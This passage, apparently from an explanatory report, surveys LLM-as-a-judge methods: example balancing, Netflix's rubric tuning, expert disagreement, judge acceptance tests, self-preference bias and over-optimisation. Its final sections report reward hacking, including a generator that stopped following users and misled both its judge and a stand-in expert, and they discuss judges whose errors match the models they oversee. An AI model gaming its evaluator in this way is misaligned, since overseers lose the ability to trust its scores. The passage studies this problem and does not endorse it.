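| 2 passes, 2 fails (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 passes, 1 fail | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

A set of three passes and one fail raised the judge's pass rate to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human pass rate, while a set of one pass and three fails barely changed it. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge passed 66 of the 87 answers that people had failed. Its fail-recall, the share of those answers it also failed, was therefore 24%, compared with 54% and 62% for the two balanced sets.

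Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so extra passing examples strengthen that bias, while extra failing examples must first offset it. They did not measure this directly. The evidence for the jump comes mostly from a single set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types, and from one small, old model. Still, it would be easy to include too many passing examples, because people tend to pick good outputs as illustrations.

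Engineers can remedy this with little effort by balancing the examples and averaging the results over several different sets. But balancing corrects only the overall pass rate, not the individual verdicts. Even with balanced examples, the judge's kappa with the human verdicts was no higher than 0.36, while the two annotators had a kappa of about 0.69 with each other.

### How Netflix tunes a rubric

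The most detailed account of rubric tuning comes from Netflix. Each week, a model there writes hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why a member might like a title, such as its resemblance to a film they have already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built one judge for each of three criteria that every explanation must meet. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential.

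Netflix's writing experts wrote the guidelines, which also served as the judges' first rubrics. Trained raters then labelled about 900 explanations and gave a reason for every fail. The explanations were a mix of real outputs, traps written by the experts, and borderline cases generated by a model. About 54% were fails, far more than in normal use, because the tuning relies mainly on failures. The judge's results on this set are therefore a poor guide to how many bad explanations the live system produces.

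The tuning repeats the following steps:

1. The judge labels the examples with the current rubric and gives a reason for each label.
2. The system scores the rubric on a separate validation set and keeps the best rubric so far. It stops if every measure is good enough.
3. A meta-judge looks at the training examples that both the judge and the human rater failed, and checks whether their reasons match.
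4. Another model receives the examples with wrong labels, along with those that the judge failed for the wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric.

The score in step 2 is

$$s = 3 \times \text{fail-recall} + \text{pass-recall} + \text{reason agreement}$$

Reason agreement is the share of all human-failed examples that the judge also fails for the same reason. A bad explanation that the judge passes therefore lowers two of the three terms. In a set of 54 bad and 46 good explanations, catching one more bad one for the right reason adds 4/54, or about 0.074, to the score, while passing one more good one adds 1/46, or about 0.022. The system will therefore accept a rubric that wrongly rejects three more good explanations to catch one more bad one.

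That tradeoff makes sense for Netflix because it can tolerate losing some good explanations. When the judge rejects an explanation, the generator gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, and the system drops the explanation if it still fails. But Netflix can't undo a member's seeing a misleading explanation. The judge's reasons also have to be right, because the generator uses them in its next attempt.

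Netflix's meta-judge only compares the judge's reason with a person's, which is easier than deciding whether a reported fault is real, as the meta-judge in DeepSeek's loop had to do. On 300 such pairs, it agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time. Kong, Tan and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the judge itself is nearly as accurate. The judge and meta-judge also come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes, and the check on 300 pairs only partly addresses that concern.

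To see whether the rationales helped, the team ran the same procedure with labels alone. They repeated the comparison eight times for each criterion, shuffling the data each time and testing on examples held out from the tuning.

| Criterion | Result of adding rationales |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fail-recall improved more than with labels alone, but pass-recall suffered |
| 2 | No clear difference, as the original rubric was already close to the best possible |
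| 3 | Fail-recall and reason agreement improved, with a slight gain in pass-recall; tuning on labels alone achieved almost nothing |

On the third criterion, every rubric produced by label-only tuning had much worse fail-recall than the original, so the system kept the original. This is good evidence that adding rationales can make tuning work where labels alone would fail, but it comes from one company and three undisclosed criteria. The team did not compare its method with other ways of optimising prompts.

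Netflix also tested the whole system on tens of millions of members for five weeks. Explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and raised sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test didn't separately measure how much the tuned judges contributed. Netflix has people rate a new sample every week to check that the judges' ratings still match theirs.

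### When the experts disagree

No amount of tuning can make a judge agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. Suppose two doctors grade answers as pass or fail, and each is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the other. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. A perfect judge would agree with each doctor 90% of the time, so anyone who took either doctor's labels as the truth would conclude that the judge was wrong about one answer in ten.

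For scores, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a report from the testing company ETS, give the equivalent formula:

$$\text{cor}(M, T) = \frac{\text{cor}(M, H)}{\sqrt{\text{cor}(H_1, H_2)}}$$

An expert's "true" score is the average that many such experts would give. A judge's correlation with the true score can't exceed 1, so its correlation with one expert's scores can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two experts. If two experts correlate at 0.49, a judge that tracks the true score perfectly will correlate with either of them at only 0.70.

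A judge can therefore agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does. Matching the level of agreement between experts suggests that the judge is about as reliable as one more expert, and it may still have room to improve.

Experts may also disagree because they want different things, which this reasoning overlooks by treating disagreement as random error. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, give the example of a tutor's hint that one teacher considers good support and another considers giving away the answer. A judge trained on both teachers' ratings may learn a compromise that neither would defend. Thomas and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find criteria that need a clearer definition. They also point out that if all raters measure "engagement" by raised hands, they will agree closely but overlook quiet students who are paying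 attention.

Disagreement also varies widely between criteria, so a single average can mislead. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and several AI models rate 200 conversations in which one person tells another about a personal problem. The raters scored 21 dimensions in all, such as whether the listener gave practical advice or made the speaker feel understood. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

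The median kappa between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked from examples in its prompt, was 0.60, with a range of 0.17 to 0.86. The experts' agreement with one another varied about as much, from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. They mostly agreed about things visible in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), but agreed much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29).

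The model tended to do better where the experts agreed more, with a correlation of 0.67 between its kappas and theirs. For crowdworkers, the correlation was 0.17. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, so the model's slightly higher median kappa doesn't show that it was better than the experts.

A low kappa between judge and expert can mean that the judge is poor or that the question is vague. In some cases the judge is clearly the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained annotators on 242 customer-service conversations. In the telecom calls, annotators and models gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but on two safety measures the annotators' averages were three to six times as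 high as the models'. All three annotators scored safety far higher than the models did, so differences between annotators can't explain the gap.

### Deciding whether a judge is good enough

Testing companies faced this decision long before language models, when they began to score essays by computer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out criteria that are still in wide use. As Casabianca and colleagues summarise them, an automated scorer should meet three conditions:

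- Its weighted kappa or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70.
- Its kappa with a human is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- Its average score differs from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The correlation threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49). The difference in average scores is also limited because a judge can rank answers well but be too lenient, which correlation doesn't measure.

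A fixed threshold is a poor fit for subjective work. In the empathy study, the experts' own kappas fell below the 0.70 threshold on roughly three-quarters of the dimensions. Thomas and colleagues list accepted or reported values in education research from 0.38 to 0.93, depending on the task.

A scorer can also meet the usual criteria and still predict the true score badly. ETS found one test question on which the automated scores had a kappa of 0.86 with human scores and almost the same average, yet did poorly on a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

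$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(M - T)^2]}{\text{var}(T)}$$

This measure is 1 if the machine always gives the true score and 0 if it does no better than giving every answer the average score. On that question it was 0.25. Random errors in the human scores lower the highest possible kappa, but not the highest possible value of this measure. Calculating it requires at least some answers with two or more human ratings, and it has no generally accepted pass mark.

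Newer tests drop the fixed threshold and check whether the judge could replace one of the human raters. The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*) needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose three doctors and a judge have each rated 100 answers. For each answer, the test checks whether doctor A's rating or the judge's is closer to the other two doctors' ratings. Ties count for both, so the judge might be at least as close as A on 85 answers, and A at least as close as the judge on 80.

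The judge beats doctor A if its 85% is significantly higher than A's 80% minus an allowance, which researchers set to reflect how much cheaper the judge is. The test repeats this comparison for the other two doctors and corrects for making three comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half the doctors, which here means two of the three.

However, this test can pass a useless judge when nearly all outputs are good. Suppose that 95% of answers are good and that each doctor misjudges 5% of answers at random. A judge that approves every answer will do better than a given doctor on the good answers that the doctor wrongly rejects, which are 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of the total. It will do worse on the bad answers that the doctor catches, which are 0.05 × 0.95, also 4.75%. Because these shares are equal, with an allowance and enough answers the judge passes the test even though it catches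 no bad answers. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a successor that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and usually three human ratings of each, then replaces one of those ratings with the judge's. The judge passes if this increases disagreement within the group by no more than a small margin, by default a tenth of its original level. If three doctors have an agreement of 0.60 on a scale that corrects for chance, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the group's agreement must stay reliably above 0.56 when the judge's ratings are included.

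Because the scale corrects for chance, this version detects the judge that passes everything. In the example above, the doctors' agreement would be about 0.45 and the minimum about 0.39. Swapping in the judge would lower agreement to about 0.20.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough for a decision. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used the prompt that suited it best. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for a judge to preserve.

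Results can look much better when researchers have many judges to choose from. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the original test to 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. Models passed on 90 of 103 criteria, but the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models. With so many attempts, some may pass by luck, so a team that picks the best configuration should test it again on new ratings. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that judges still need checking against human ratings.

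Medical studies rarely go this far. Of the 49 studies in the scoping review, 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and 21 used one to four. The experts who took part wrote or labelled reference answers, rated the same outputs as the judge, or checked a sample of its ratings afterwards. Reference answers are the strongest check, according to the review, because they provide an independent standard to compare the judge's ratings against. Some experts were specialists with decades of experience, others were graduate students, and six studies didn't state their experts' qualifications.

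In 36 of the 49 studies, researchers did not test the judge for bias. Only one study looked for differences by race, gender or social status, and none checked whether the judge's ratings stayed stable over time. About 40% didn't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell whether the examples in them were balanced.

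## Can a model fairly rate its own outputs?

A self-rating is a rating of an output by the model that wrote it, or by a judge built from the same base model. In one-pass rating, the model writes an answer and rates it in the same response, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with its proofs. In fresh-prompt rating, the same model rates the finished answer after seeing only the question and that answer, as if someone else had written it. A same-base judge starts from the same base model as the model that wrote the answer, but further training on ratings has changed its weights.

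### What a model can catch by rereading

Suppose a model has learned that adults can safely take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual limit is 4 grams. A patient asks about the limit, the model answers "6 grams", and then it rates its answer for accuracy. It passes the answer because it checks it against the same wrong limit. Rating the answer in a fresh prompt doesn't help, because the error is in the weights. A judge built on the same base model will probably pass the answer too, unless the experts' ratings happened to correct that error.

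Suppose the model has learned that the limit is 4 grams but writes that this equals twelve 500 mg tablets. On rereading, it can multiply 12 by 500 mg, get 6 grams and detect the contradiction. This rating adds information because the model checks the answer against something it had learned but didn't use while writing.

Most models make both kinds of error, and training changes the mix. Suppose 100 bad answers contain 60 slips and 40 false beliefs. If the judge catches 80% of the slips and none of the false beliefs, its fail-recall is 48%. If training on its ratings then removes three-quarters of the slips, 15 slips and 40 false beliefs remain. The judge catches only 12 of those 55 errors, so its fail-recall falls to 22% even though the generator has improved.

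### Training a model on its own ratings

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of one higher-scored and one lower-scored answer (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*). The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the higher-scored answer more likely relative to the lower-scored one without a separate reward model. The updated model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

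This raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about ten points. The test uses a GPT-4 model, not people, to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

Later that year, Wu and colleagues extended the method to meta-rewarding, in which the model also rates its own ratings and so gets direct practice at judging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, credit this step with improving the agreement of the model's judgements. DeepSeek's meta-judge learned from mathematicians, but here the same model writes the outputs, rates them and rates the ratings, so a false belief can survive all three steps.

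Later results were less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model:

| Round | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Answer length (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 100 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 124 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 158 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 185 |

The model's raw win rate rose in every round, but after the first round it won mainly by writing longer answers. It also judged answers poorly. On pairs with a known winner, it picked the winner only about 60% of the time, and a weaker Mistral model did no better than chance.

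Zhou and colleagues improved on this by adding a second signal from the same model, which measured how much DPO training had changed the probability of each answer. In the weaker model, this signal and the model's explicit ratings disagreed on about half of the pairs. The researchers trained the two signals to agree and used only the pairs where they agreed. The corrected win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct then rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds. Self-rating can evidently produce gains, at least as measured by GPT-4, if researchers discard the doubtful ratings. However, because both signals come from the same model, they can still be wrong about the same pair.

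Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the answers are known. Zhang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by ordinary self-rewarding, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 57.1 to 58.7, then fell to 58.5 and 55.8. In their own version, the model compares possible next steps instead of scoring whole solutions, and its average score rose from 55.9 to 60.6.

Both trends depend heavily on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions. The fall from 58.7 to 55.8 comes from seven questions on those tests, and the model's average on the other four tests rose slightly. The step-by-step version got eight more questions right on the two small tests, but it also gained 0.8 to 2.3 points on each of the other four, so the evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the decline.

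### Did the gains come from a stronger judge?

Before the self-rewarding rounds, Zhang and colleagues taught their model to judge by training it on more than 4,000 comparisons written by OpenAI's o1, which was then a much stronger model. Some of their model's later gains may therefore have come from o1's knowledge.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on AI feedback in general. A common recipe at the time was to fine-tune a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, then train it on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The preference step often raised win rates by more than ten points. But fine-tuning the same base models on GPT-4's answers, without a preference step, worked as well as the two-step recipe or better. Adding GPT-4's preferences after fine-tuning on its answers helped very little.

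The feedback had mostly made up for weak training examples. The test was even biased in favour of feedback, because the same model supplied the preferences and graded the results.

Gains from a stronger judge are therefore poor evidence for self-rating, where the judge and the generator are the same model. However, the experiment doesn't show that self-rating is useless. A developer whose model is already the strongest has no stronger model's answers to copy. The experiment is also a poor guide to human feedback, since people usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A doctor who has no time to write 1,000 example answers may still be able to rate 1,000, and those ratings can contain knowledge that the generator lacks.

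### What the theoretical guarantee proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can succeed even from a poor start. Their reward is not a judge's rating, however. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

No model reads the answer and assesses it. An answer earns a high reward simply because the model was likely to write it.

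With this reward, the RLHF objective, with its penalty $\beta$ on change, has a simple ideal solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, "6 grams", 60% of the time and "4 grams" 40% of the time. It gives "6 grams" 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. A correct answer that started at 60% would also have reached 96%. The method makes the model more consistent in giving the answer it already favors, whether that answer is right or wrong.

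The theorem covers the more realistic case in which the model learns from $n$ sampled comparisons per round. It limits the share of prompts on which, after $T$ rounds, the model still gives its own likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\; q^{\,T-1}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2}$$

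Here $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. The quantity $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer in any round, and $\gamma$ measures that answer's smallest lead over the runner-up. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so starting with thinly spread probability soon stops being a handicap. The remainder halves each time $n$ quadruples.

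The formula doesn't refer to the correct answer, so "works" means that the model settles firmly on the answer to which it already assigned the highest probability. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The method can still be useful where that answer is usually right, and they cite experiments in which this kind of reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But the theorem doesn't cover the method of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model reads an answer and scores it.

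### Does a model favour its own work?

A model that can recognise a fault may still judge it more leniently in its own output. Rating one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants is called self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference.

When a model rates its own outputs above those of other models, its outputs may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored all the selections without knowing which model had made them. On a seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections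 among the best.

Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to tell selections apart, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. But the selections contained no text written by the models, so the experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar style.

For written answers, researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse. Even that isn't enough, because a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging other people's answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

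$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}[s(\text{own wrong answer})] - \mathbb{E}[s(\text{another model's wrong answer})]$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge picks the given answer over a better one. Qwen2.5-72B had failed 50 questions on a general knowledge test. Its average $s$ was 62% for its own wrong answers and about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

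Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5, used in place of human experts, decided which summaries were inferior.

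On the general knowledge test, however, the remaining self-preference rose steadily with the size of the Qwen model, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that more capable judges were not reliably fairer. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as nearly equal. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

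Precise rubrics don't remove the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass for its own code as for code from unrelated models. When cases were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. These mistakes were rare, since 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

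Self-preference was smaller but still important on HealthBench's medical rubrics. GPT-5 favored itself by more than four points out of 100 compared with how it treated other models, while two Llama 4 models showed no clear bias towards themselves. The comparison used a majority vote of five AI judges in place of physicians' verdicts. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, so doctors who review self-ratings may want to check the communication and referral criteria more often.

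### Does it matter whether the judge knows who wrote the answer?

In one-pass rating, the context shows that the model wrote the answer. Rating in a fresh prompt can hide this. None of these studies compares the two methods directly, but a second experiment by Chae and colleagues suggests that hiding authorship helps. They showed judges the same kinds of selections labeled "your own selection" or "another language model", and some of the labels were false.

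| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling an answer as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to answers with this label. A developer can easily avoid this effect by having the model rate its answers in a fresh prompt that doesn't mention the author.

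That won't hide a familiar style from a judge built on the same base model. The closest evidence comes from Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026). *Who Judges Matters* studied four older families of open models. Each judge rated text from a smaller or larger model in its family, but none rated its own text.

Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, because comparing one judge's ratings of different families' answers mixes bias with answer quality. In that kind of comparison, Qwen judges favoured Qwen's answers by 16 points and Yi judges appeared unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. With the answers fixed, Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, a gap of 7.6 points. Qwen's gap was also 7.6 points. The gap averaged 6.7 points across the four families, and adding human quality labels to the analysis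 did not shrink the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Word fragments in that text were about twice as predictable to the judges as those in other text, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Training a judge on expert ratings might weaken the preference when it shares a base model with the model it rates, but this experiment didn't test that.

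### Mistakes that the judge shares

In the Qwen example, removing self-preference would have lowered the judge's support for its own wrong answers only from 62% to about 43%, leaving most of the problem. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the 43% to isolate bias, but a generator trained on these ratings would still learn from the wrong answers.

These remaining errors are especially harmful when the judge and generator share them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers.

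Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it more. Some of the difference was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

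A judge from another developer can help if it makes different mistakes. But when Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, they found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so it may not describe current models well. If the trend has continued, though, a second AI judge will do little to catch a wrong dose that both models have learned.

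## When the generator learns to please the judge

When a generator trains on a judge's ratings, the ratings can keep rising while experts see quality fall. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

A generator can exploit a judge's mistakes without any knowledge of the judge. For example, the hospital group's generator might write eight answers to a question about chest pain. Seven are ordinary, and the judge gives each of them about 6 out of 10. The eighth is warm and reassuring but never mentions calling an ambulance. The judge overrates a warm tone, so it gives this answer a 9. Training makes answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely, so the reassuring answer gains the most. Next time, perhaps two of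 the eight answers will be like it. After enough training steps, nearly all of them will be, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI paper on which most of the later experiments build, distinguish several ways this can happen. The mildest is random error. Say that the judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$. The answers with the highest scores are then partly the best ones and partly the luckiest ones. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the share of a gain in score that is real is

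$$\frac{\text{expected gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality has a variance of 4 and the judge's error has a variance of 1, an answer that the judge scores two points above average is about 1.6 points better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but higher scores still go with higher quality.

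Something else must therefore cause the fall, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better among those people rated, so the judge learned to score length highly. The generator then writes longer and longer answers until the extra length is only padding, which the judge still rewards.

They also described a more worrying possibility, that the generator actively manipulates the judge. They didn't think 2022 models could do this, but warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

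### How far training can safely go

Tracing the whole rise and fall would have taken more human ratings than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller judges on most of these comparisons. They used each judge both to train a generator by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of $n$ answers from a fixed generator. With enough optimisation, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the judge's score kept climbing.

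Two simple formulas fit the stand-in's score $R$, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. $\alpha$ reflects how much quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that improvement. In the first formula, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the gain is zero. The researchers chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

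Larger judges and judges trained on more data withstood optimisation for longer. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Buckley and colleagues' diagnostic judge needed far fewer comparisons, presumably because it started from a much more capable model. Larger generators did not over-optimise more. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, because it had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

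More ratings help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons behind the judge, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $\sigma$ is how much quality varies between possible answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm sets the limit, so once $K$ is larger, further training can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. If $p$ is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 20%.

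A formula of this form also fitted their experiments very well, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the proof assumes that nobody uses earlier ratings to decide which outputs to compare next. That assumption fails when experts rate outputs from a generator already trained on their earlier ratings, so the limit may not apply to the full loop.

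Over-optimisation also occurs when the ratings come from experts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model against a judge that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The judge's scores for the model rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The largest drop was in how natural and unrepetitive the replies were. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

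A single "Okay" is harmless, which may be why the psychologists' choices did not lead the judge to penalise it. The judge scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect a problem that only appears across many replies. AI models also graded the benchmark, so psychologists might not have seen the same decline, but three different graders all recorded one.

### A judge can pass its tests and still fail in training

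Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, checked whether a judge that agrees closely with experts on a fixed set of test outputs is also safe to train on. In place of human experts, they used the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then provided the rewards for training small generators, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, the stand-in expert rated the generators' answers to 1,000 prompts that were not used to train them.

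Judges that scored immediately did well on the fixed test. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 87.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for chance, as kappa does, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Yet every generator that trained on one of these judges over-optimised. The judge's ratings climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the stand-in's ratings rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it either.

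Judges that reasoned first gave a different result, provided that they had learned from the stand-in's written reasoning as well as its scores:

| Judge | Agreement with the stand-in | Stand-in's ratings of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores straight away | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, scores straight away with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
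| 4B, reasons first, learned from scores and reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from scores and reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The agreement figures would have been useless for choosing between these judges. The judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, and the one with the lowest agreement produced generators that the stand-in rated more and more highly. The test outputs came from a mixture of existing models, none of which had trained against the judge. Such a test measures how the judge handles ordinary outputs, but training depends on how it handles the most misleading outputs the generator can find.

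The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason for about 43 tokens, or word fragments, led to worse over-optimisation than one that reasoned for about 200. The version that used nearly 1,000 did better on average than both.

### Outputs that deceived both judges

With the reasoning judges, the stand-in's ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. From the ratings alone, this looked like a breakthrough. The judge and the stand-in both rated the generators highly on new prompts, so there was no gap between their ratings to indicate over-optimisation.

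The researchers then read 100 outputs from the Llama generator that had trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge. The generator had stopped doing what users asked and consistently used the same strategy to mislead the judge into giving it a high score. This is close to the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues had thought beyond the models of 2022, although nothing in the experiment shows that the generator intended to deceive. Reinforcement learning rewards any text that earns a high score, including text that misleads the judge.

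The strategy was hard to block. Liu and colleagues had seen misleading outputs in preliminary runs, so the stand-in's instructions already included rules against them. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but it still misled the stand-in.

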